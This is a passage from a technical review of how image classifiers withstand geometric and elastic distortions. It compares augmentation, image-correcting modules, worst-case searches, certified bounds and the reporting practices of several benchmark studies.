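Networks trained on distorted images are more accurate under distortion than networks with elastic filters, but less accurate on clean images. Much of the filters' apparent robustness comes from their higher clean accuracy. Under the stronger distortion, accuracy drops from its clean level by 10.3 points for the ordinary network, 9.0 for the network with elastic filters, and 3.8 for the one trained on distorted images. The clean accuracy of the elastic filters may be slightly inflated, because Gulshad and colleagues used the clean test images to choose the filter settings.

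The results were different on STL-10, a dataset with 5,000 training images of 96 by 96 pixels. Elastic filters raised the clean accuracy of a ResNet-152 from 84.10 to 94.48 per cent, and they also helped against elastic distortion, rotation, zoom, occlusion and noise. Better scores on distorted images are to be expected when clean accuracy rises by ten points. Training on distorted images helped a different network, WRN-16, against elastic distortion but did not help the ResNets. A network would normally be expected to benefit from training on the distortion it is tested on, so the ResNet result may reflect the training settings rather than a general weakness of augmentation.

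A third approach is to straighten the image before classifying it. A spatial transformer network (STN), which Jaderberg and colleagues introduced in 2015, contains a small module that predicts an affine map for each image and uses it to resample the image. The classifier then takes the resampled image as input. Training adjusts the module to produce maps that lead to correct classifications. A more flexible version predicts the positions of control points and interpolates between them with a thin-plate spline, so it can also correct bending.

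The flexible version can fold the image while trying to repair it. Zhang, Chen and Lui (2023), in *Deformation-invariant Neural Network and Its Applications in Distorted Image Restoration and Analysis*, give the example of a distorted 9 that such a correction turns into an 8. Their own design, DINN, rules out folds. It treats each position in the image as a complex number *z* and describes the correcting map *g* by its Beltrami coefficient

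$$\mu=\frac{\partial g/\partial\bar z}{\partial g/\partial z}.$$

Where μ is 0, the map turns tiny circles into circles. Elsewhere it turns them into ellipses whose length is (1 + |μ|)/(1 − |μ|) times their width, or 3 times for |μ| = 0.5. The map scales small areas by |∂*g*/∂*z*|²(1 − |μ|²), which is positive when |μ| is below 1. One part of DINN estimates μ from the image and keeps |μ| below 1, and another part computes the corresponding map. The classifier that follows was trained on clean images and is left unchanged.

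Zhang and colleagues tested a different dataset for each type of distortion.

| Test accuracy, per cent | Plain network | STN, affine | STN, spline | DINN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, affine distortion | 82.73 | 94.90 | not tested | 96.32 |
| CIFAR-10, elastic distortion | 78.47 | not tested | 81.94 | 84.58 |
| Fashion-MNIST, both | 70.29 | 77.21 | 80.63 | 83.06 |

Correcting the image helps in every case, most of all for affine distortion, where the correction takes only six numbers. The affine distortions were severe, with rotations of up to 60 degrees and scaling factors from 0.2 to 0.6. If these factors apply to the digit's size, a digit 20 pixels tall shrinks to between 4 and 12 pixels. On Fashion-MNIST, the spline version scored 3.4 points higher than the affine one, presumably because an affine map can't undo the elastic part of the distortion.

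Zhang and colleagues attribute DINN's lead over the spline version to the absence of folding. That is plausible, but DINN also leads by 1.4 points on affine distortion, where the competing STN doesn't fold images either. Some of DINN's advantage must therefore come from something else, such as a better module for estimating the correction.

The comparison with the plain network is also hard to interpret, because Zhang and colleagues trained the correcting modules on distorted images but don't make clear whether they did the same for the plain network. If they didn't, the results in the table reflect both the modules' design and their training on distorted images. Training a plain network on the same images would separate the two effects. Zhang and colleagues argue that retraining a large classifier this way takes a lot of computation and might reduce its accuracy, which is a practical reason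 to put a small module in front of it instead.

### Does training on similar distortions spoil the test?

Mu and Gilmer hold that training on a benchmark's corruptions "defeats its purpose". Their network averaged 98 per cent after training on all 31 corruptions, but this measures only how well it learned those 31. The runs with one corruption left out suggest that it would do much worse on a corruption nobody had anticipated.

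To avoid overlap between training and testing, researchers usually exclude the exact test corruptions from training. Kireev and colleagues left overlapping augmentations out of their main comparisons and marked the results for Gaussian noise separately. They add that removing Gaussian noise from the test would not be enough, since training on it also affects the scores for other types of noise. Mintun and colleagues argue that augmentations that look similar to the test corruptions need the same caution as identical ones. By that standard, elastic_transform scores need caution when the network was trained with rotation, shear and translation.

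The rule would be difficult to apply strictly because ordinary training often moves the images. A common recipe for CIFAR-10 pads each image by four pixels on every side and then crops it at a random position, which shifts the content by up to four pixels. That is more than elastic_transform typically shifts the centre of a CIFAR-10 image at any level. A network with "no augmentation for robustness" may therefore have been trained on many shifted images, unlike the plain MNIST network that failed on shifted digits.

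There is also a good case for training on similar distortions. Simard and colleagues wanted a program to read handwriting, which slants and wobbles. If an engineer knows that a camera will sometimes be tilted, leaving tilted images out of the training set would make the product worse. Mintun and colleagues also found that training on simple alterations helps with more complicated ones that resemble them, and that adding dissimilar alterations does little harm. A broad mixture may therefore cover many distortions that its designer never considered.

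The two sides disagree less about training than about what a score means. If a network was trained with rotations and shears, a high score on elastic_transform is good evidence that it handles such movements but weak evidence that it handles unfamiliar distortions. To test the second claim, Mintun and colleagues propose dividing the alterations into training, validation and test sets, as researchers already do with images. ImageNet-C has only 15 corruptions, and many augmentation methods use about ten basic operations, so researchers can easily fit a method to the benchmark by accident. The validation set also matters because Kireev and colleagues, like many others, chose their training radius by its score on the test corruptions. They checked this choice on the four extra corruptions of CIFAR-10-C and arrived at the same radius, but those four resemble the test corruptions.

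Training the same model with and without the distortions used in the test shows how much its results depend on training with them. *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (2026), a study of detecting faulty arrangements of objects in photographs, tests its models on images with changed zoom or brightness. One version trains with zoom and brightness changes over the same ranges as the test, and the other trains without them. The version trained with the changes does better on unaltered images, but the study bases its conclusions about robustness on the other version.

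## What worst-case search and certified bounds show

Testing a classifier on random distortions measures its average accuracy. A worst-case search counts an image as correct only if the classifier gets every distortion tried on it right. The search can miss the worst distortion, so it tends to overestimate worst-case accuracy. A certificate is a proof that no distortion within stated limits changes the classifier's answer. Such a proof can fail even when an image is robust, so certificates tend to underestimate worst-case accuracy, and the true figure lies between the two estimates.

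### Searching over rotations and shifts

In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) rotated each MNIST and CIFAR-10 test image by up to 30 degrees and shifted it by up to 3 pixels along each axis. They chose the distortion in four ways: one random draw, the worst of ten random draws, a gradient search, and a search over a grid of 775 combinations (31 angles and 5 shifts per axis). The gradient search took 200 small steps, each in the direction that most increased the network's loss.

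| Accuracy, per cent | Undistorted | One random draw | Worst of ten | Gradient search | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 99.3 | 94.2 | 73.3 | 79.8 | 26.0 |
| MNIST, trained with random rotations and shifts | 99.5 | 99.4 | 98.3 | 98.8 | 95.8 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 92.6 | 60.9 | 20.1 | 62.7 | 2.8 |
| CIFAR-10, trained with random rotations and shifts | 90.0 | 90.9 | 79.9 | 85.9 | 58.9 |

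The ordinary CIFAR-10 network classifies 61 per cent of images correctly after one random distortion, but only 3 per cent correctly under all 775. Some images are much easier to misclassify than others. If every image had the same 60.9 per cent chance of being classified correctly on each random draw, only 0.7 per cent would be classified correctly on all ten draws. The actual figure is 20.1 per cent.

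Gradient search was weaker than ten random guesses in all four cases, and on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network it was no better than a single guess. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and shift and found many low peaks where a gradient search gets stuck. MNIST had fewer peaks but large flat areas, where the gradient gives no direction to follow. Gradient search works much better on pixel values, where the peaks it reaches tend to be similarly high.

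Rotation lowered accuracy more than translation did. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 66.2 per cent under the worst shift alone and 24.7 per cent under the worst rotation alone. On MNIST, it was 89.8 and 71.0 per cent. The MNIST network averages its final features over all positions instead of ending in fully connected layers, which may explain why it was much more accurate on shifted images than the plain network on MNIST-C.

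Lost image content does not explain the failures. When Engstrom and colleagues added a black margin around the CIFAR-10 images so that no part of them could leave the frame, grid search still reduced accuracy to 6.6 per cent.

Training on the worst of ten random distortions at each step raised grid accuracy on CIFAR-10, the share of images classified correctly at every point on the grid, to 69.2 per cent. Training with a slightly wider range of distortions raised it to 71.2 per cent, and adding a majority vote over several randomly distorted copies of each test image raised it to 81.5 per cent.

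The grid has gaps between its angles, which are 2 degrees apart (a difference of half a pixel at the edge of a digit image), and between its shifts, which are 1.5 pixels apart. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) reports only slightly lower accuracy on a finer grid of 7,500 combinations. The gaps therefore seem to matter little in practice, but even a finer grid does not prove that a network is correct between the grid points.

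### Searching over displacement fields

A displacement field for a CIFAR-10 image has 2,048 free parameters, far too many for a grid search. Gradient search is more successful here, probably because with so many parameters, some small change nearly always increases the loss.

Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, looked for the field *u* that minimises

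$$\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}(u)+\tau\sum_{p}\sum_{q\,\text{next to}\,p}\|u(p)-u(q)\| .$$

The first term falls as the network moves towards a chosen wrong answer. The second, weighted by τ, adds up the differences between the displacements of neighbouring pixels, so it is zero for a uniform shift and large for a rough field. The search produced the chosen wrong answer for at least 99.95 per cent of images on three undefended MNIST networks, and for 98.8 and 99.6 per cent on two undefended CIFAR-10 networks. The method has no fixed limit on displacement, so these rates don't show how far the pixels had to move.

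In *ADef*, Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson (2018) built a deformation from many small ones, choosing each by a gradient step. They demonstrated the method on MNIST and ImageNet.

Optimised displacement fields may look less like natural elastic distortions than the smoothness term suggests. *Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (2021) reports that, whatever the smoothness weight τ, they tend to shuffle pixels within small regions, especially where colours change sharply, instead of altering the overall shape. Such fields test a network's sensitivity to local disorder more than its tolerance of bent strokes.

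*Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) sets a firm limit instead. Its elastic attack starts with a number between −ε and ε for each pixel and direction, smooths these numbers with a Gaussian of σ = 3, and adjusts them by gradient steps. Simard's method uses nearly the same ingredients but draws the numbers at random. By the formula for random fields, a random draw would typically move the content by only 0.05ε per axis, because positive and negative values cancel. With the same smoothing and limits, an adversary can move the content by almost ε, about 18 times as far, by giving neighbouring numbers the same sign.

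Kang and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes against five types of attack at various strengths, then tested each network against all five. Three types limited the change in pixel values in different ways, one limited the change in the image's JPEG representation, and the fifth was elastic. Training against the elastic attack helped much less against the others. At ε of 4 or more, it generally improved accuracy against strong elastic attacks but reduced it against every other type. The elastic results may overstate robustness, since they were not confident that their search had found the most damaging fields, even with 100 steps.

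### Conflicts between tolerance of noise and of movement

Engstrom and colleagues also tested networks trained against small pixel changes. On MNIST, this training reduced grid accuracy from 26.0 to 1.2 per cent. The loss came from shifts, since accuracy under the worst shift fell from 89.8 to 34.1 per cent while accuracy under the worst rotation hardly changed. On CIFAR-10, grid accuracy rose slightly, from 2.8 to 6.0 per cent. Elsewhere, mild training of this kind improved average accuracy on elastic_transform, so it does not always make networks less robust to geometric distortions.

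Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that a conflict between robustness to different perturbations is almost unavoidable in a simple two-class model. Suppose an image has one strong pixel, which averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, and 900 faint pixels, which average +0.1 and −0.1 respectively, each with a standard deviation of 1. The strong pixel alone identifies the class almost perfectly, and so does the sum of the faint ones.

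An adversary who can change every pixel by 0.2 can reverse the sign of the faint pixels' average but hardly affects the strong pixel, so a classifier that resists pixel changes must rely on the strong pixel. An adversary who can shift the image by up to 3 pixels along each axis can move the strong pixel to any of 49 places and hide it among the faint ones. A classifier that resists these shifts must therefore rely on the faint pixels. Tramèr and Boneh proved that no classifier can resist both attacks well. With *N* possible places, the average of its worst-case error rates under the two attacks is at least ½ − *O*(1/√*N*), where ½ is the error rate of guessing.

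The conflict was milder in real networks. On MNIST, a network trained against pixel changes had 91.4 per cent accuracy on them but about 0.2 per cent on the worst rotation and shift. A network trained against rotations and shifts had 94.6 per cent accuracy on those and zero on pixel changes. Training on whichever attack was worse for each image gave 83.8 per cent accuracy when the adversary could choose either. Without any conflict, 91.4 per cent would be possible. On CIFAR-10, the same training gave 65.7 per cent, compared with a possible 71.0 per cent.

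Resisting each attack separately did not protect the networks from a mixture, such as half the permitted noise with half the permitted rotation and shift. Mixtures reduced accuracy from 83.8 to 62.6 per cent on MNIST and from 65.7 to 56.0 on CIFAR-10. (Tramèr and Boneh call these "affine" attacks, but the word refers to the mixing and not to affine distortions.)

Some of the conflict on CIFAR-10 may be due to a failure of training. Tramèr and Boneh point out that rotation and translation leave black areas at the image's edge. A program could check for these and choose between two specialised networks. Its average accuracy over the two attacks would be about 77 per cent, while their best jointly trained network reached 73.0 per cent.

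### A proof for every angle

A range of angles produces infinitely many rotated images, so a proof has to cover whole intervals of angles at once. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) describes how an earlier method, DeepG, does this and presents a much faster version, Super-DeepG. Both methods compute a lower and an upper bound on each pixel's value, each a linear function of the angle θ.

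Suppose a pixel has the value 0.2 in the original image, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its value rises by 0.08 per degree as the image turns one way and by 0.12 per degree as it turns the other, so between −2 and 2 degrees its graph is a lopsided V. The lower line comes from three steps:

1. Sample some angles and find the line that fits most closely under the sampled values. At −2, −1, 1 and 2 degrees the pixel has the values 0.44, 0.32, 0.28 and 0.36, and the best line is 0.30 − 0.02θ. It fails between the samples, because at 0 degrees it gives 0.30 and the true value is 0.20.
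2. Calculate how fast the gap between the pixel's value and the line can change. Here the limit, called a Lipschitz constant, is 0.1 per degree.
3. Divide the interval into short pieces and check the gap at the middle of each. With pieces one degree long, the lowest gap is −0.05. Within half a degree of that point it can fall by another 0.05 at most, so lowering the line by 0.10 makes it safe. The result, 0.20 − 0.02θ, lies on or below the pixel's value at every angle.

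The upper line works the same way. A verification program then carries the bounds for all pixels through the network, layer by layer. If the lowest possible score of the correct class stays above the highest possible score of every other class, no angle in the interval can change the answer. If it doesn't, the result is inconclusive, because the bounds also include images that no rotation can produce.

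Interpolation is one reason these proofs are difficult. As the image rotates, the point that supplies a pixel's value moves from one grid square to the next, and the slope of that value plotted against the angle can change abruptly, as at the bottom of a V. For pixel noise, the range of each value is given. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) calls geometric robustness intrinsically much harder to verify for this kind of reason, and uses bounds made of several straight pieces, which fit more closely than a single line.

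Shorter intervals also make the bounds tighter. For MNIST rotations of up to 30 degrees, Cohen and colleagues certified 86 of 100 digits with intervals of 6 degrees and 98 with intervals of one degree. The maximum possible was 98, because the network misclassified two of the undistorted digits. Super-DeepG took 0.4 seconds per digit, compared with 211 seconds for DeepG. The piecewise method had certified 91 digits with intervals of 6 degrees, taking 28 seconds per digit.

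### Certificates from random distortions

Randomised smoothing changes the classifier to make it easier to certify. In Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2021), in *DeformRS*, the new classifier rotates the image by many random angles between −λ and λ and averages the original network's answers. Let the leading class have an average score of *p*₁ and the runner-up *p*₂. Starting from an image parameter of θ instead of 0 moves the range of random angles, which replaces a share |θ|/2λ of it. The leader's score can fall by at most that share and the runner-up's can rise by at most as much, so the answer stays the same as long as

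$$|\theta|<\lambda\,(p_1-p_2).$$

With λ = 40 degrees and scores of 0.95 and 0.03, the certificate reaches 36.8 degrees. It applies to the averaged classifier, not the original network. The program estimates the scores from 100,000 random samples, so the certificate also has a chance of being wrong, which Alfarra and colleagues set at 0.1 per cent.

This argument assumes that rotations add up exactly, but interpolation prevents that. Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020) explain in *TSS* that rotating an image twice by 15 degrees blurs it more than rotating it once by 30. Alfarra and colleagues avoid the problem by adding the angles first and resampling the original image once. Their guarantee therefore covers an adversary who controls the angle inside the program, but not one who supplies an image that is already rotated.

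Li and colleagues cover the second case. They rotate the image to closely spaced angles, 556 of them in one CIFAR-10 setting, and use random pixel noise to certify the prediction within a small distance of each rotated image. They also calculate an upper bound on how far any image between two neighboring angles can be from the nearer one. If this bound is smaller than the certified distance, the proof covers the whole range. To avoid sudden changes at the border, they black out everything outside the largest circle that fits in the image, which removes about a fifth of its area.

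| Certified accuracy, per cent (limit) | Cohen and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Alfarra and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation | 98.0 (30°) | 97.4 (50°) | 96.9 (30°) |
| MNIST, scaling | 99.0 (2%) | 97.2 (30%) | 98.7 (20%) |
| MNIST, translation | 98.0 (1 pixel per axis) | 99.6 (8 pixels) | 99.2 (5 pixels) |
| CIFAR-10, rotation | 65.0 (10°) | 70.6 (10°), 63.6 (30°) | 91.8 (10°) |
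| CIFAR-10, scaling | 75.0 (1%) | 58.8 (30%) | 90.3 (20%) |
| CIFAR-10, translation | not reported | 80.8 (20 pixels) | 88.8 (5 pixels) |

Cohen and colleagues' scaling limits are presumably percentages. Their 2026 results give the firmest guarantee because they involve no chance of error and apply to the network itself. However, the results cover the smallest ranges and only 100 test images per network. Cohen and colleagues also certified 63.1 per cent of 10,000 images for rotations of up to 10 degrees on a different CIFAR-10 network, which was trained specifically for geometric certification.

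Li and colleagues also attacked their certified classifiers. For CIFAR-10 rotations of up to 30 degrees, accuracy under attack was 69.4 per cent and certified accuracy was 63.6 per cent, so the true worst-case accuracy on their test images almost certainly lies between these figures. An ordinary network's accuracy was 21.4 per cent under the same attacks.

### Certified ranges and benchmark displacements

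Rotating a CIFAR-10 image by 10 degrees moves its content by an average of about 1.6 pixels per axis, close to the typical displacement of 1.7 pixels at level 1 of elastic_transform in CIFAR-10-C. But level 1 also combines all the affine distortions at once, and it stretches or squeezes each axis by about 10 per cent, ten times the scaling that Cohen and colleagues certified on CIFAR-10.

Alfarra and colleagues certify such combinations. They measure an affine distortion by the Euclidean norm of its six displacement parameters, with coordinates running from −1 to 1 across the image. A typical level 1 distortion measures about 0.23. Their classifier is certified up to 0.50 for 50.4 per cent of CIFAR-10 images, so a typical level 1 distortion is within the certified range for at least half of them. However, the certificates don't apply to the benchmark's stored images, because those have already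 been resampled.

Certificates for elastic distortion cover much smaller movements. *Efficient Certification of Spatial Robustness* (Ruoss, Baader and colleagues, 2020) bounded each pixel's value over every position it could reach, then tightened the result by limiting how much neighbouring displacements could differ. With displacements of up to 0.5 pixels per axis, the method certified 76 per cent of MNIST digits on one network without this smoothness limit, and 85 per cent when neighbouring displacements could differ by at most 0.1 pixels. On a CIFAR-10 network, the figures were 34 and 42 per cent. On another MNIST network, without the smoothness limit, only 5 per cent of digits remained certified at 0.9 pixels.

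Simard's elastic distortions typically move ink by 1.4 pixels per axis, well beyond these limits. The elastic part of level 5 in CIFAR-10-C typically moves content by 0.54 pixels. The limit of 0.5 applies to every pixel, and more than half the pixels in a typical level 5 image would exceed it. Its displacement field is also about four times as steep as the smoothness limit of 0.1 allows.

Alfarra and colleagues certified 90 per cent of MNIST digits and 60 per cent of CIFAR-10 images against arbitrary displacement fields with a total length of 2 pixels. This length combines the displacements of all pixels, so a uniform shift of a CIFAR-10 image can be only a sixteenth of a pixel. They also certified images against fields made from a few broad cosine waves. These fields can look like natural variation in handwriting, but the waves are too broad to reproduce the fine bending in the higher benchmark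 levels.

Each type of test therefore misses something different. CIFAR-10-C includes stretching, shear and rough warping, which Engstrom and colleagues' grid omits, but its rotations are smaller and it uses only one random draw per image and severity level. A gradient search can test much larger elastic distortions than current certificates cover, but it may miss a distortion that causes an error.

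Certificates also don't establish that the original label is still correct after the distortion. Alfarra and colleagues certified at least 80 per cent of MNIST digits for rotations of up to 100 degrees. At some of those angles, a reader may be unable to tell a 6 from a 9.

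## How studies on small datasets report the results

To check or compare a result on distorted images, a reader must be able to reproduce the images. Eight papers, seven of them from 2025 or 2026, illustrate how far published descriptions make this possible. Some came from a search of the preprint server arXiv for work since June 2025, and the others from the literature on the benchmarks. A sample like this can show which details papers leave out, but not how often they do so.

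Two of the eight papers appear in this report for the first time. *Normalized Radon Cumulative Distribution Transforms for Invariance and Robustness in Optimal Transport* (Beckmann, Beinert and Bresch, 2025) classifies distorted MNIST digits by comparing them with a few labelled examples, without a neural network. *uTHCD-C* (Preethi, Meeradevi and Arun Prakash, 2026) presents a benchmark of handwritten Tamil characters. In six of the eight studies, the researchers made their own distorted images.

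| Study | Geometric distortions | Border rule | Strengths reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mu and Gilmer | shear, scale, rotation, translation; no values in the paper | not stated | one each |
| Caprio and colleagues | shift of 3 pixels to the right | not stated | one |
| Kayyam and colleagues | shift ±3 and ±4 pixels, rotation ±30° and ±40°, scaling 0.8 to 1.2 | not stated | one or two each, as plots |
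| Beckmann and colleagues | rotation 0° to 360°, scaling 0.75 to 1 per axis, shift up to 20 of 128 pixels | not stated | one combined range |
| Dinh and Deny | rotation in steps of 36°, shift in steps of 2 pixels | wraps around | every step |
| Preethi and colleagues | elastic, at most 1 to 6 pixels | not stated | average of five levels |

The other two, Sabour and colleagues' paper and *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, use CIFAR-10-C, whose stored images make most of these details unnecessary. The same is true of MNIST-C, since anyone can download the images, though Mu and Gilmer's paper gives no angles or shear factors. But the strengths matter when someone runs the code with other settings. *TestifAI* (2026), a method for estimating robustness from a limited number of tests, names the MNIST-C library as its software for distorting digits. To obtain exact reference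 scores, it applies every configuration in its chosen range to every test image, so the library's name alone does not identify the test.

### Parameters, borders and random draws

Even a stated parameter can be ambiguous. Kayyam and colleagues give their ranges only in a figure caption, where "±30°" could mean a random angle between −30 and 30 degrees or a turn of exactly 30 degrees in either direction. Ink 10 pixels from the centre would move by an average of 2.6 pixels in the first case and 5.2 in the second. They also contradict themselves about which version of their network handles distortion best. In the text, they recommend replacing the correct training match in more than 70 to 80 per cent of cases, but in a caption they recommend 20 to 30 per cent. Because they report the results only in plots, a reader can't easily tell which is right.

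Beckmann and colleagues show how little space a complete description takes. In their experiments on synthetic symbols, the pixel at row *j* and column *k* of an *N* by *N* image takes its value from

$$\Big(j+a_1\sin\frac{2\pi f_1k}{N},\;\;k+a_2\cos\frac{2\pi f_2 j}{N}\Big),$$

with random amplitudes *a* and frequencies *f* from stated ranges. They also name the interpolation method and publish their code. From this one line a reader can work out that an amplitude of 7.5 pixels and a frequency of 2 on a 256-pixel image move the content by at most 2.9 per cent of the width along each axis, with a steepest slope of 0.37. Each coordinate shifts by an amount that depends only on the other one, so the image can fold only if the product of the two steepest slopes exceeds 1. At the most extreme settings in the paper, the product is 0.54.

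Their MNIST experiment is harder to compare with others because it rotates digits through the full circle and keeps both the 6s and the 9s. Confusing the two could lower a classifier's accuracy by about ten percentage points. Dinh and Deny removed the 9s, so the highest achievable accuracy on "rotated MNIST" differs between the two papers.

Omitting the rule for filling the border probably matters little on MNIST, where a three-pixel shift rarely pushes ink out of the frame and black is the obvious filling. Clothes in Fashion-MNIST fill more of the image. A four-pixel horizontal shift removes a seventh of the columns, and the result may depend on whether the program fills the gap with black, repeats the edge or wraps the image around.

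Caprio and colleagues describe their procedure in unusual detail, including the random seed (739101) that selects the 2,000 test digits. The test shifts these digits to the right, which requires no further random numbers, so others can repeat it exactly. Their method, CDEC, scores 61.73 per cent and the Bayesian comparison 59.73 per cent. But losses can depend on the direction of the shift, as in Dinh and Deny's experiment, so the ranking might change if the digits were shifted up instead.

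The two-point gap may also be due to chance, since it is no larger than the margin of error on 2,000 images. Caprio and colleagues resampled the test images to estimate an interval for the difference on clean digits, 0.42 to 0.81 points, but gave no interval for the shifted digits. Using the same digits for both methods should narrow the margin, though by an unknown amount.

Papers that report variation measure different things. Caprio and colleagues trained each method three times on the same data. Beckmann and colleagues repeated their classification with different training examples, and their best accuracy on distorted MNIST digits was 65.2 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Neither approach measures how much a score would change if the same distortion were generated again with new random numbers. The accidental variation between Kayyam and colleagues' test sets comes closest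 to measuring this.

### How averages hide geometry

Mu and Gilmer publish a full table of results, and recalculating their averages from it shows that they include the clean digits as a sixteenth condition.

| Accuracy, per cent | Published mean | 15 corruptions | Four affine distortions | Other 11 corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.21 | 90.68 | 85.94 | 92.40 |
| ABS | 82.46 | 81.36 | 81.40 | 81.34 |
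| Second architecture, trained against GAN attacks | 81.14 | 79.95 | 85.27 | 78.02 |
| PGD-trained | 80.06 | 78.84 | 82.05 | 77.67 |
| Second architecture, PGD-trained | 78.86 | 77.55 | 85.27 | 74.74 |
| Capsule | 77.60 | 76.14 | 87.97 | 71.84 |

(A GAN, or generative adversarial network, is a network that learns to produce images, in this case misleading ones.)

Including the clean digits raises the weaker networks' means more but does not change the ranking. The plain network's mean rises by 0.5 points and the capsule network's by 1.5, because a clean accuracy near 99 per cent raises a low average more than a high one.

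The choice of corruptions affects the ranking far more. The capsule network has the worst mean result over all 15 corruptions but the best over the four affine distortions, while ABS drops from second to last. Someone who used the overall mean to choose among the six networks for badly aligned scans would therefore reject the capsule network, even though it handles affine distortions best.

The affine mean also obscures the fact that about nine tenths of the capsule network's lead comes from translation. The capsule network is 7.4 points more accurate than the plain one on translation, 0.7 on shear and 0.3 on scale, and 0.2 points less accurate on rotation. Averaged over shear, scale and rotation, the capsule network scores 96.0 per cent and the plain one 95.8, a difference that a second training run could easily reverse. Describing the capsule network as better on affine distortions therefore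 overstates a result that is mostly about shifted digits.

The capsule network's last place overall also depends largely on a few corruptions. Brightness, stripe and fog cause 65 per cent of its errors. Without them, its average accuracy is 89.7 per cent, compared with 90.0 per cent for the plain network.

When a robustness score divides a network's accuracy loss on each distortion by a reference network's loss, geometric distortions can have almost no effect on the result. In Mu and Gilmer's relative mCE, the capsule network scores 531, and the plain network, which is the reference, scores 100 by definition. Brightness lowers the capsule network's accuracy by 79.7 points and the plain network's by only 1.9. That ratio of 42 accounts for more than half of the capsule network's score, while the four affine distortions together account for 4 per cent. The capsule network's average score on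 those four is 88, which means that on average it loses less accuracy on them than the plain network does.

### A full case: handwritten Tamil characters

Preethi and colleagues used uTHCD, a dataset of 90,950 character images in 156 classes, written by 753 people. They defined ten corruptions at five severity levels and applied them to the original 64 by 64 pixel images, then enlarged the results to 224 by 224 for the networks. The random seed for each corrupted image depends on the image's index in the dataset, so every network receives the same distorted characters. They tested nine networks, all pretrained on ImageNet.

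Preethi and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation. They divided the images into five parts and trained each network five times, each time testing it on a different part left out of training. They calculated the mCE relative to VGG16-BN, an older convolutional network. The appendix lists accuracy on each corruption, averaged over the five levels. The elastic CE in the table below is calculated from those rounded averages.

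| Network | Clean accuracy, per cent | Elastic accuracy, per cent | Elastic CE | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 97.82 | 95.9 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Swin | 97.57 | 93.7 | 1.05 | 0.83 |
| EfficientNet | 97.77 | 94.4 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| GoogLeNet | 96.33 | 91.2 | 1.47 | 0.98 |
| VGG16-BN | 97.00 | 94.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SqueezeNet | 95.74 | 92.1 | 1.32 | 1.10 |
| RegNet | 97.73 | 93.5 | 1.08 | 1.25 |
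| ShuffleNet | 97.27 | 92.7 | 1.22 | 1.55 |
| MnasNet | 97.11 | 93.2 | 1.13 | 1.85 |

Elastic distortion is the second-easiest corruption in the benchmark by average accuracy across the nine networks, after stroke thinning, which redraws the character with a finer line.

Here too, the networks rank differently by mCE than by elastic distortion alone. GoogLeNet has a better mCE than the reference but makes nearly 50 per cent more errors on elastic distortion, the worst result of any network. MnasNet has the worst mCE but beats three networks on elastic distortion. Its poor mCE comes mostly from noise. Its accuracy under Gaussian noise is 0.8 per cent, against 86.1 per cent for VGG16-BN, so it makes about seven times as many errors. This corruption alone contributes about 0.7 to its mCE of 1.85.

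Small gaps in the elastic column are hard to judge because Preethi and colleagues give standard deviations over the five folds for clean accuracy and mCE, but not for individual corruptions. The standard deviations for clean accuracy range from 0.11 to 0.68 points, so Swin may trail VGG16-BN by 0.3 points on elastic distortion only because of variation between folds. ConvNeXt's lead of 1.5 points over the next network is more convincing.

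The paper doesn't make clear how strong the distortion is. It gives a "max. displacement" of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 pixels for the five levels, or 1.6 to 9.4 per cent of the image's width, but no smoothing width (σ). If the program follows Simard's method, the limit could apply to the random numbers before smoothing or to the finished displacement field. With σ = 4, the typical displacement at level 5 would be about a quarter of a pixel if the limit applies before smoothing, and about 2 pixels if it applies after. Even with a typical displacement of 2 pixels, the effect depends heavily on σ, since a σ of 2 would fold 18 per cent of the image and a σ of 8 almost none. A reader of the paper therefore can't tell whether the networks withstood strong bending or were tested with hardly any, though the released code should settle this.

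Training may also have prepared the networks for distortion, because Preethi and colleagues randomly rotated the training images by up to 7 degrees, which moves ink at the edge of a 64-pixel image by up to 3.9 pixels.

In uTHCD-C, the "scale" corruption resizes the image to 128, 64, 32, 16 or 8 pixels and then back to 64, so the character keeps its size and loses detail. That leaves one geometric corruption out of ten, and the benchmark's mCE mainly measures robustness to noise, blur and loss of detail. In MNIST-C, "scale" is an affine distortion, so scores on the two "scale" corruptions cannot be compared. Becker and colleagues describe a similar problem with Gaussian blur, which two widely used collections of corruptions implement with different parameters and severity scales.

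The levels of "scale" are also uneven. The first two never make the image smaller than the original, and Preethi and colleagues note that they have little effect on accuracy. VGG16-BN averages 57.2 per cent over all five levels. If it scores 97 per cent on the first two, as it does on undistorted images, it averages about 31 per cent on the other three.

Ordinary five-fold testing puts characters by the same writer in both the training and the test images. Preethi and colleagues therefore also tested on writers left out of training, 226 at a time. Compared with a similar split with shared writers, ConvNeXt's mCE stayed at 0.81, but EfficientNet's rose from 0.88 to 1.14. Separate elastic results for this test would be interesting, because elastic distortion is supposed to imitate differences in handwriting, but the paper doesn't give them.

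### One number for five levels

An average over severity levels does not show where a network begins to fail. VGG16-BN loses 3.0 points on average under elastic distortion in uTHCD-C. That average could come from a loss of 3 points at every level, or from no loss at the first four levels and 15 points at the last. In the second case, the network would be reliable up to a displacement of 4 pixels but not at 6. Preethi and colleagues supply the results for each level with their code.

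For elastic_transform, the average also mixes affine distortion at the low levels with rougher distortion at the high ones. On CIFAR-10-C, a network that scored 76, 79, 84, 87 and 89 per cent from level 1 to level 5 would average 83 per cent, and so would one that scored 90, 88, 84, 79 and 74.

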